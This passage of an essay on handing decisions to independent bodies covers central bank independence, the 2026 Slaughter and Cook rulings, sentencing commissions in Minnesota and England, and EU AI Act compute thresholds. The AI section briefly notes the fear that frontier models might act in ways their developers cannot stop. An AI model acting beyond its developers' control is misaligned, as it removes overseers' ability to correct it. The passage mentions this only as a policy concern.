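Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence for independence in 1993. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries on legal features such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank must lend to the government, and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3 per cent. Italy, New Zealand and Spain had some of the least independent banks and average inflation between 7 and 8.5 per cent. With few exceptions, countries with more independent banks had lower inflation, and independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment.

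Data from sixteen countries cannot show what caused what. Adam Posen argued in the same year that countries with a powerful financial industry get both low inflation and an independent central bank, because banks lobby for both. Because of the hyperinflation of 1923, German voters would probably have punished governments for inflation whatever the law said about the central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, using about 60 countries, found in 1997 that legal independence explained little about inflation once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade and government debt. Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Xavier de Luna later found that most of the 29 countries they studied had brought inflation down before they made their central banks independent.

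Two 2010 studies by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan show how much the result depends on the method. When they pooled 59 earlier studies, they found that journals had favoured striking results, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this. When they analysed more than 100 countries and let the effect vary between them, they found it in only a minority. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) have since reported a clearer effect in 118 developing countries. Overall, the effect seems to be modest, dependent on local politics, and much smaller than the 1993 chart suggested.

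Legal independence is also a crude measure of actual independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that in poorer countries legal independence predicted inflation poorly, but how often governments replaced central bank governors predicted it well. Turkey is an extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. In September 2021 the bank began cutting its rate from 19 per cent, when inflation was just under 20 per cent. By October 2022 official inflation had passed 85 per cent.

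Carola Binder (2021) used country reports written for investors to measure political pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. In a typical year, politicians pressured about one bank in ten, almost always to loosen policy, and higher inflation tended to follow. Banks with strong legal protection also came under pressure.

For the United States, Thomas Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, collected records of every personal contact he could find between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Contact need not involve pressure, so Drechsel relied on late 1971, when Nixon was pushing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to ease policy before the 1972 election. White House tapes recorded some of the conversations. Drechsel assumed that pressure was the main reason for the unusual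 number of contacts then, and used this to separate its effect from other movements in prices, output and interest rates. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by about 8 per cent and adds nothing to output. That is close to what Barro and Gordon's equation predicts, though the estimate depends heavily on one president and on a decade with many other causes of inflation.

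Markets now react to public pressure on the Fed within minutes. Francesco Bianchi, Howard Kung and Thilo Kind measured how President Trump's first-term tweets attacking the Fed moved the prices of contracts that pay out according to future interest rates. They looked only at a short window around each tweet, so they could be fairly sure that nothing else had moved the price. Together the tweets lowered the interest rate investors expected by about a tenth of a percentage point, evidently because investors thought the Fed might give in.

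Independent central bankers can still make mistakes. Although no president had forced it to, the Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, by which time American consumer prices were rising at about 8 per cent a year.

### Two rulings on 29 June 2026

American law protected the Fed and many other agencies by limiting the president's power to dismiss their members. The leading case concerned William Humphrey, a conservative on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. Congress had said that a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, his executor sued for his pay, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the firing was illegal. Congress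 then relied on that ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, to create dozens of agencies with similar protection.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president, that the FTC uses executive power when it makes rules, investigates firms and sues them, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss its members at will.

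Roberts's argument about accountability is a serious rival to Pettit's, and it draws on the same founders. Alexander Hamilton warned in *The Federalist* that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell who is at fault. He wrote that "safety in the republican sense" consists of dependence on the people and responsibility. Madison described a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest official up to the president, and from the president to the community. On this view, a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss for her decisions holds a small unchecked power of the kind republicans fear. She can write a rule and prosecute a firm under it, and voters who dislike the result have nobody to vote out. Roberts added that such officials remain subject to politics, because freedom from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress.

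Pettit can welcome that last point. Congress sets an agency's mandate, and hands-off control requires the agency to depend on Congress, provided Congress acts through legislation and not through private calls from committee chairmen. Hamilton's point about blame is harder to answer, but it applies better to some decisions than others. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision only if they see its results before they vote and the president is running again. Low interest rates bring their benefits first and their harms later, often after the election, and Nordhaus's cycle depends on that delay. A president in a second term will not face the voters again.

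Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accepted that accountability matters but said Congress had balanced it with other constitutional values, including stability and impartial administration. Presidents still chose the FTC's chair and influenced its budget, and the agency's priorities shifted with each administration. She also pointed out that the ruling weakens other safeguards. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to come from one party, but a president who can fire the rest can leave only members of his own party in office, as Trump had done.

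Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but also gave the best republican reply to him. Gorsuch thought the idea of neutral expert agencies had always been partly a fiction, and noted that Humphrey owed his job largely to party loyalty. But Congress had given these agencies sweeping powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed no president could command them. A firm that displeases the White House might survive one hostile regulator, but after *Slaughter* it could face several, all answering to the president. Gorsuch's remedy is to return those powers to Congress and the courts, which would satisfy a republican if it happened.

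On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the Fed is different. The case concerned Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on the Fed's board. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency posted a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the board, she had signed two mortgage agreements two weeks apart, each naming a different home as her main residence. Less than half an hour after the post, Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates for months, wrote that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he announced that he had fired her, the first time in the Fed's 111 years that a president had tried to fire a governor.

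Roberts, joined this time by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices, refused to let the dismissal take effect while Cook's lawsuit continues. The ruling set out what "for cause" requires:

- Courts can review the president's reasons.
- The cause must be substantial. Judges should look at how serious the alleged misconduct is, how far it bears on the job, and whether it shows unfitness or just a wish for a "more congenial" replacement.
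- The president must explain the evidence and allow a reply by a set deadline before deciding. A demand on social media does not count.
- A court may keep the governor in office while the case is pending.

Under a weaker rule, Roberts explained, any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and knowing this would weigh on governors when they voted. This is the republican objection to the kind master, though Roberts did not rely on republican theory to make it. McEntarfer, whom Trump dismissed 24 days before he tried to dismiss Cook, had no protection like Cook's. The ruling did not decide whether Cook did anything wrong, and Trump can still start again with a proper hearing.

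### Is history enough?

The majority had to explain why its new rule did not apply to the Fed. Roberts compared the Fed to the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and its successor of 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the banks' directors, and presidents could not command them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is so far the only exception, and later cases may depend on whether an agency has a counterpart from the founding era. That will matter for any AI regulator Congress might create.

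Justice Clarence Thomas answered that those banks did not officially set monetary policy and had no power over anyone else, while the Fed's board can fine banks up to $1 million a day. He added that the Fed's designers admired the German Reichsbank and thought little of the American tradition. In *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Peter Shane agrees with Thomas about the history, though he thinks *Slaughter* was wrong. An article in Just Security also calls the historical argument faulty. Sunstein, in *The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact*, finds the analysis "brisk and thin" and suspects that a sense of what the country needed drove it. Kavanaugh almost admitted this when he warned that doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

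The charge that the exception rests only on history is slightly overstated. Roberts recalled that the Continental Congress had printed money until it was nearly worthless and realised that it "would have to tie its own hands". He quoted Hamilton on resisting "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and wrote that governments often favour short-term gains over long-term growth. These are eighteenth-century versions of the self-interest and commitment arguments. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurring, put the self-interest argument in modern terms, citing former Treasury secretaries on politicians' incentive to favour short-term growth.

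As Brookings notes, Roberts treated the Fed's history as decisive. Congress has practical reasons to want an independent central bank, but in his view the Constitution allows one because of the precedent set by the First and Second Banks of the United States. Sotomayor asked why those practical reasons should protect only agencies that influence money, and nobody in the majority gave a good answer. An agency could meet all four conditions better than the Fed does and still lose its protection because Congress had nothing like it in 1791.

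*Slaughter* leaves a little room for independent statisticians. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and he distinguished the power to sue people from powers of an "investigative and informative nature". A bureau that only collected and published figures might qualify, though Congress would probably have to move it out of its cabinet department.

The Fed remains exposed in other ways. Presidents choose its chair and can attack it in public. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, notes that it is still unclear whether a president can fire the heads of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks, who take turns voting on interest rates alongside the governors. That power would let him change who votes on rates without firing a governor.

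### Borrowers and savers

Interest rates also move money between people. If the rate rises by one percentage point, a family with a $300,000 variable-rate loan pays about $3,000 more a year, and a retired couple with $300,000 in the bank may receive about that much more. People who lose their jobs are hurt the most. When the Fed raised its rate to nearly 20 per cent in 1981 to end the inflation of the 1970s, unemployment rose to 10.8 per cent by late 1982. Majone wanted elected politicians to make every decision that redistributes resources, which on a strict reading would include setting interest rates.

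Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, offers a more workable test in *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks a legislature should insulate an agency from politics only where it has trouble keeping its own promises, people broadly agree on the aim, and it can set a clear goal and monitor whether the agency meets it. The agency also should not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values. The test excludes only big choices because every policy helps some people more than others. A central bank aiming at stable prices does not choose borrowers or savers as its beneficiaries. Rates rise and fall over the years, many people borrow when young and save when old, and parliament can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits.

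Tucker's reply is persuasive for ordinary rate changes if someone else has set the goal. Britain comes close to this. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, the Bank of England chooses the rate, and its governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than a percentage point. Congress gave the Fed a looser mandate, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without ranking them. The Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation, and it still weighs jobs against prices when the two conflict. A republican should want Congress to set the inflation target, or at least vote on it.

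Contestation is weak in both countries. Anyone can compare inflation with the target, and committee members publish their dissents, but borrowers cannot appeal against a rate. An appeal would be hard to design because a rate applies to everyone at once and delay would defeat the rate's purpose. The remaining checks are legislative hearings and the power to change the mandate, so it is important that legislators use them. Both checks also depend on honest price figures.

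Tucker's test gives weaker support for shielding a central bank's crisis measures from elected politicians. When the Fed buys bonds on a huge scale, it raises the price of assets that mostly belong to the wealthy. When it rescues one failing firm and lets another collapse, it chooses which one survives. These decisions resemble government budgeting more than setting interest rates. Roberts drew a similar boundary in a footnote to *Cook*, where he declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy.

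## Criminal sentencing

Sentencing is Pettit's main example of a decision that passion distorts, because politicians can win votes from public anger about a particular burglar's sentence even though few of them care what it is. With interest rates, by contrast, politicians may want a particular outcome themselves.

### Ten crimes a year

Suppose a country sentences 10,000 offenders each year to community service instead of a year in prison, and 0.1 per cent of them commit a murder, a rape or an equally grave crime in the year they would have been in prison. Prison would have prevented those ten crimes. Suppose also that prison leaves people harder to employ and better connected to other criminals, so that former prisoners commit grave crimes more often in later years than people who did community service.

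| Grave crimes per 10,000 offenders | Prison | Community service |
|---|---|---|
| During the year of the sentence | 0 | 10 |
| In later years | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 20 |

Community service spares five people from becoming victims, but nobody can ever identify them. The ten victims in the first row are known, and their families can truthfully say that a tougher judge would have prevented the crime. The 25 crimes by former prisoners cause no scandal about lenient courts, because the courts sent those offenders to prison. Even if the government made community service ten times safer, there would still be one such crime a year, which would be enough for an opposition politician to attack the policy.

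The assumption that prison can make people more likely to reoffend is realistic for short sentences. A 2019 study by Georgina Eaton and Aidan Mews for Britain's Ministry of Justice compared people who served less than a year in prison with similar offenders who received community or suspended sentences. The former prisoners were about four percentage points more likely to reoffend within a year. However, the study could match people only on information in official records, and it provides little evidence about the rare grave crimes that cause an outcry.

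Pettit's best-known example is William Horton, whom 1988 campaign advertisements called Willie. Horton was serving life without parole for murder in Massachusetts when he failed to return from a weekend furlough in 1986. The next year he raped a woman in Maryland and attacked her fiancé. George H. W. Bush raised the case repeatedly in his 1988 presidential campaign against Michael Dukakis, the Democratic governor of Massachusetts. A group supporting Bush broadcast an advertisement with Horton's photograph, and the Bush campaign then ran one showing prisoners filing through a revolving gate. Horton is black and the Maryland victims were white, so critics accused the advertisers of exploiting racial fear.

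Pettit points out that crime figures in Massachusetts compared well with those of other states, and thinks Dukakis arguably lost the initiative because of the case. He writes that other politicians learned to "always stay at the front of the pack that bays for revenge." Bush also benefited from a growing economy, so it is hard to say how many votes the case changed.

The case fits Pettit's argument less well than he suggests, because Horton had not received a light sentence. Massachusetts had sentenced him to life without parole but still let him out for weekends. Furloughs can help prisoners prepare for release, but that is a weak reason to give them to someone who is never due to be released. A local newspaper, the *Lawrence Eagle-Tribune*, investigated the programme, and public anger helped to correct the bad policy. The state ended furloughs for first-degree murderers in April 1988, months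 before the Bush campaign exploited that anger in its advertisements.

Pettit's Australian example is New South Wales, where parties competed at elections to look tougher on crime. He cites figures from 2000 showing that the state imprisoned people at twice the rate of neighbouring Victoria, with no visible reduction in crime. But Victoria has long imprisoned unusually few people, so this competition probably explains only part of the gap.

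### A commission with a limited number of cells

Since 1980 Minnesota has had something close to the sentencing commission that Pettit recommends. Its Sentencing Guidelines Commission has 11 members, including judges, a prosecutor, a public defender, a police officer and members of the public. The commission uses a grid to recommend sentences based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. Judges may depart from the recommended sentence if they give reasons, and either side can appeal. The commission's changes take effect unless the legislature passes a law to stop them.

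At first, the commission also wrote the grid to keep the state's prisons below 95 per cent of capacity. If it lengthened sentences for robbery, it had to shorten them for something else, a trade-off that politicians don't have to make when they promise tougher sentences.

This lasted until 1989, when the legislature responded to several widely reported rapes and murders by raising penalties for violent crime and telling the commission to make public safety its primary consideration, ahead of prison capacity. The imprisonment figures fit that history. In 1980 Minnesota had about 50 prisoners per 100,000 residents and the United States about 140. By 1990 the national rate had more than doubled, while Minnesota's had risen by about half. Over the next 20 years Minnesota's rate grew faster in percentage terms than the country's, reaching about 185, compared with about 500 nationally. This is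 weak evidence because it comes from one state, and Minnesota imprisoned few people even before it had a commission.

Studies that compare many states have found similar results. Thomas Marvell examined nine states with guidelines in 1995 and found slower prison growth where commissions had taken prison capacity into account. Sean Nicholson-Crotty reported in 2004 that guidelines tied to prison resources reduced imprisonment, while other guidelines tended to increase it. Don Stemen, Andres Rengifo and James Wilson followed all 50 states from 1975 to 2002 and found lower imprisonment rates in states that had both adopted mandatory guidelines and abolished discretionary parole. But the guidelines weren't randomly assigned, and lawmakers who tell their commission to consider prison numbers probably want fewer prisoners anyway, so the results may partly reflect that preference.

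The federal system shows that a sentencing commission at arm's length from politicians can still be as severe as they are. Congress told the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would make overcrowding unlikely. The guidelines took effect in 1987, but the number of federal prisoners rose from about 24,000 in 1980 to about 219,000 in 2013. Congress bears much of the blame because it set long minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, but the commission then built its drug guidelines around those minimums.

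### The Sentencing Council for England and Wales

In England and Wales, Parliament sets the maximum penalty for each crime, and judges sentence individuals under guidelines that the Sentencing Council has written since 2010. *Imposition Guideline* (Davis, 2025), a letter to the government from the judge who then chaired the Council, describes how it works. Eight of its 14 members are judges or magistrates. The others include the chief prosecutor, a police chief, a defence lawyer, an academic and someone who represents victims. The Council drafts a guideline over several monthly meetings and usually consults the public for 12 weeks. It must also consult the Lord Chancellor, who is the justice minister, and a committee of MPs. It publishes an estimate of how many prison places the guideline will require. Courts must follow the guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of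 justice.

In March 2025 the Council published a revised guideline that dealt partly with pre-sentence reports, in which probation officers describe an offender's background, attitude to the crime and the risk they pose. The law already requires a report unless the court thinks it unnecessary, but the Council had evidence that courts were going without reports they needed. Its own judges had heard appeals by pregnant women and sole carers of young children who had been sentenced without one. The guideline therefore listed groups for whom a report would "normally be considered necessary", including people from an ethnic, cultural or faith minority.

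On the day of publication Robert Jenrick, the opposition's justice spokesman, told the House of Commons that the guideline would make prison less likely for minorities and called it a "two-tier approach to sentencing". Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor, asked the Council to remove the whole list. When it refused, she introduced a bill, and the Council put the guideline on hold. The bill became law on 19 June. UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025) bars guidelines on pre-sentence reports from referring to offenders' "different personal characteristics", which include race, religion and cultural background.

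### Anger against expertise, or Parliament correcting a judgment?

The Council had discussed the guideline at 15 meetings. Of 150 responses to its consultation, only eight objected to the entry on minorities. The previous government, formed by Jenrick's own party, had welcomed the fuller guidance. Mahmood's officials reviewed the text two days before publication and raised no concern about the entry. Jenrick's main claim was wrong. A report gives the judge information, and *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* (Davis, 2025) explains that it often counts against the offender, for example by showing that he does not understand the harm he did. This fits Pettit's account of an opposition politician who stirs up anger and a government that does not dare to resist it.

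In *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline*, Mahmood (2025) accepts that ethnic minorities receive different sentences and that the government must deal with it. But nobody knows why the gap exists, and she argues that people who answer to voters should decide what to do about it. She also thinks that encouraging judges to ask for reports on some groups and not others is itself unequal treatment.

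Davis answered that the list concerned only information and expressed no policy. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier letter, which said the Council had included ethnic minorities because better information was one way to address the disparity. Reducing a disparity between groups is a policy aim, even if the means are modest.

Probation officers' time is also limited. Gill (2025), in *David Lammy should reverse the proposed “democratic lock” over the Sentencing Council*, defends the Council and calls the change remarkably minor, but describes it as a way to allocate scarce reports. If reports are scarce, giving one defendant higher priority lowers another's. Policy Exchange's *Two Tier Justice* (2025) points out that the list would not cover a white man unless he belonged to one of the other groups on it.

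Supporters of the guideline also appealed to equality. In Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Council Guidelines Debate* (2025), the Liberal Democrat Lord Marks argues that England already has a two-tier system, because courts are far more likely to imprison minority defendants than white ones. He wanted people who commit similar crimes to receive similar sentences, while Mahmood wanted courts to apply the same procedure to everyone. Sentencing data can show how large the gap is, but not which kind of equality should take priority. Eight objections among 150 volunteers are also not enough to establish what the rest of the country would accept.

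Jenrick misled people about the guideline, but Parliament was still entitled to overrule it. The June Act was a reasonable use of hands-off control because Parliament debated a general rule in public, passed it, and left the Council to write everything else.

### A minister's consent

The government went further in September 2025, when it announced a change that the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Secretary introduces democratic lock over Sentencing Council* (2025) presents as ending a "democratic deficit". Under section 20 of the *Sentencing Act 2026*, in force since March 2026, the Council cannot issue a guideline unless both the Lord Chancellor and the head of the judiciary consent. Either may refuse only if they consider refusal necessary to maintain public confidence in criminal justice, and must give Parliament the reason.

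Having to give reasons is a useful safeguard, but public confidence is a poor ground for refusing a guideline. The easiest way to show a threat to it is to point to public anger, which politicians can help create. A minister who blocked a guideline would also be acting alone. Roberts (2026), in *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales*, argues that a government interested in democratic accountability would have put guidelines before Parliament. Roberts, a former member of the Council, also objects to section 19, which requires the Lord Chancellor's approval for the Council's annual plan. A minister can use that power to keep a subject off the agenda, so that no guideline on it is ever drafted.

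Others proposed milder versions. Baroness Chakrabarti suggested that the committee of MPs, rather than the minister, should give consent. Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Bill Debate* (2025) records a proposal by two former heads of the judiciary, Lord Burnett and Lord Thomas, to stop a guideline only if both the minister and the head of the judiciary thought it wrong.

In May 2026 the Sentencing Council (2026) published a guideline on hare coursing, the illegal hunting of hares with dogs, after obtaining both consents. Few voters will object on hare coursers' behalf, so this is weak evidence of how ministers will use their power to refuse consent. They may seldom need to use it, because Council members can guess what a minister would refuse and leave it out, as in Pettit's comparison with newspaper editors.

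Public anger soon affected policies that ministers had made themselves. The 2026 Act also shortens the time many offenders spend in prison, because the prisons are nearly full. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, excluded people convicted of rape and serious child sex offences from this change, saying he understood the public's "anger, anxiety and distress". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Rape, serious child sex and grooming offences barred from sentencing changes* (2026), he wanted to go further but could not, because men's prisons were at 98 per cent of capacity. Later that month he excluded hundreds more offenders. Prison space limited the politicians, as it had once limited Minnesota's commission, but in England the limit was unplanned.

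### When anger is a reason

A woman whose rapist is due to leave prison early may think he deserves to serve the time the judge announced, even if she has no view on whether he will reoffend. Reoffending figures cannot refute this, because it is a claim about justice. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment and indignation are part of treating people as responsible for what they do. Losing those feelings about rape would not make the public better at deciding how to punish it.

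English law lists punishment as a purpose of sentencing, alongside reducing crime, reforming offenders, protecting the public and making amends, and does not rank them. Pettit's commission would judge policies by their benefits and costs to the community, which favours measurable purposes over punishment. This was deliberate, as he and the criminologist John Braithwaite had argued against retribution in *Not Just Deserts* (1990). Reasonable people disagree with them, and a commission with that brief would settle the disagreement in advance. Urbinati's complaint that unpolitical bodies turn political questions into expert ones applies directly to this commission.

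Outrage also has a better record than Pettit's examples suggest. He credits the historian Oliver MacDonagh with first identifying how it works. MacDonagh was writing about Victorian Britain, where reports of appalling conditions on emigrant ships and in mines shocked the public and pushed Parliament to pass laws that few people now regret.

A useful question is whether people stay angry once they know the facts. Gill cites research showing that the British public has called sentences too lenient for years, whatever the courts were doing. Yet people asked to propose a sentence for a specific offence tend to choose one similar to the real one, or lighter. Much of the general anger therefore seems to rest on a mistaken picture of what courts do, and a deliberative poll like those Pettit recommends could show how much. Participants in such a poll would reject Jenrick's claim that the guideline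 made prison less likely. They might still accept Mahmood's objection, since she held it even after reading the Council's explanation, and they might accept the rape victim's too.

People on all sides can agree that two similar burglars should receive similar sentences, and anyone can check whether they do. An independent body is therefore well suited to keeping sentences consistent. There is no agreed standard for how severely to punish burglary, so the legislature should decide that in public. Minnesota's early rule suggests a way to do this without rewarding the loudest voices. Under such a rule, politicians who wanted longer sentences for rape would have to shorten some other sentence or pay for more prison cells.

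## Who is covered and who measures the risk: the EU AI Act and scientific panels

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, can write software, explain a blood test and carry out long, multi-step tasks on a computer. Governments worry that they could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or act in ways their developers cannot stop. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks rules on these models can concentrate on five to ten companies, because almost nobody else can afford to train one.

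Any such rule requires someone to decide which models it covers and someone to measure how dangerous those models are. Politicians have already handed similar tasks to boundary commissions, which assign streets to districts, and to statistics offices, which measure unemployment.

### Counting operations

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Before they start, they can estimate the total arithmetic required, known as training compute. Belfield explains that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. Lawmakers therefore use compute as a stand-in and apply a rule to models above a set amount, called a compute threshold. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as its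 GPT-2 of 2019.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides it is equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover even models they never release to the public.

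These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that came into force a few days before these powers began, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, a separate category. But the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has the figure of 10²⁵.

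California and New York draw the line ten times higher and add a test of the company's size.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | Any | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
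| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's legislature first passed a law based on how much a company spent on compute, then amended it in 2026 to resemble California's. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the EU's extra duties but to neither state law. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

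### A line that ages in two directions

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. This is close to the rate that researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a halving about every eight months. Suppose also that the richest companies quadruple the compute in their largest training runs each year, and that both amounts start at 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

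| | Compute for a model as able as today's best | Compute for the largest new model |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| After one year | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

A year from now, a developer could match today's best model with a third less compute than the EU's threshold. The new model could help a criminal with anything today's best model could, but its developer would not be presumed to owe the extra duties. Meanwhile, many models well behind the leaders would cross the threshold, because compute is getting cheaper and companies are using more of it.

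How to adjust the threshold depends on its purpose. If lawmakers fear a particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus, the threshold should fall by two thirds a year. If they want to watch the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do, it should rise. The Act leans towards watching the newest models. The European Commission says any update is meant to keep singling out the most advanced models, and Belfield likewise expected compute thresholds to rise so that they would catch only a few systems.

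The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its tested abilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate. This power matters more each year as developers get more capability from the same compute, but using it requires judgment, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

### Is this like drawing boundaries?

Electoral boundaries and compute thresholds both need regular updating, because people move between districts and more models pass the threshold over time. In Australia, a redistribution starts automatically when too many districts differ too much from the average size, or after seven years. The European Commission must update its threshold "when necessary", but it decides when that is. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models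 would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The Act also contains a veto similar to the one Britain's Parliament held over electoral maps until 2020. The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the legislature. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, can block that rule within three months. They can also revoke the power altogether, which is ordinary hands-off control. Vetoing a single update is riskier because it leaves an outdated threshold in place, just as blocked updates left Britain with outdated electoral maps.

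The pressure to raise the threshold comes from governments that want to help local industry. No member of the European Parliament would gain a safer seat if it moved to 10²⁶. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of such models. A French minister can openly say that Europe needs its own AI companies, whereas David Lewis could not tell North Carolina's Democrats that they would be better off with fewer seats. Still, the governments asking for a higher threshold are pursuing their own interest, while the risk falls on everyone.

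Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has spent years warning about the dangers of AI, also supported revising the threshold, together with a procedure for rebutting it. So the governments' motive doesn't show that their proposal was wrong, but it is a reason to prefer a rule agreed in advance over a negotiation each time. A legislature might, for example, set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run and require a review every January. In the example above, the threshold would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ after two years. Such a formula would need companies to report their compute honestly, though they treat the figure as a secret, and the threshold would rise as fast as the companies scaled up their training runs. But both problems would be publicly known when lawmakers voted on the formula.

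Financial regulation illustrates a risk of leaving these decisions to discretion. In the United States, a council of regulators designates firms whose failure could endanger the financial system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the council tightened its framework in 2023 and proposed to undo part of that change in 2026, and concludes that even mature designation systems follow political cycles.

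### Arguing with the Commission

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue in its notification that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do. For example, a company that trained a model inefficiently might show that the model performs far below the leading ones. The burden of proof is on the company, and the extra duties apply if the Commission finds the evidence insufficient.

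If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the company can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. In both cases the Commission hears a complaint about its own decision, which is the same weakness as in Australia's boundary process. Here, though, companies can also take the Commission to the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which can annul its decisions and reduce its fines.

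People who think the Commission has wrongly left a model out have much less recourse than companies do. They could complain to a national authority, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* shows that such an authority may ask the Commission to use its powers. The Commission does not have to act on the request. In Pettit's terms, the Act gives companies a good way to contest burdens that shared reasons do not support, but gives the public a poor way to contest missing protection. A scientific panel is supposed to help fill that gap.

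### Sixty scientists and an office with 36 staff

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel advises on how to test models and which ones to classify as carrying systemic risk. Its most important power is to send a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified. An alert needs the votes of a majority of members, at least 31.

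The panel reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It must entrust this work to the office, but it keeps the right to organise its own departments. The enforcement unit had 36 people when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had more than 1,800 even after its cuts.

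The Commission also promotes the industry it classifies. Its *AI Scientific Panel* page, which lists the experts, carries a news item about the AI Office inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt digital technology. The invitation is harmless in itself, but an office that wants European AI companies to succeed has some stake in where the threshold falls, even if all its officials are scrupulous.

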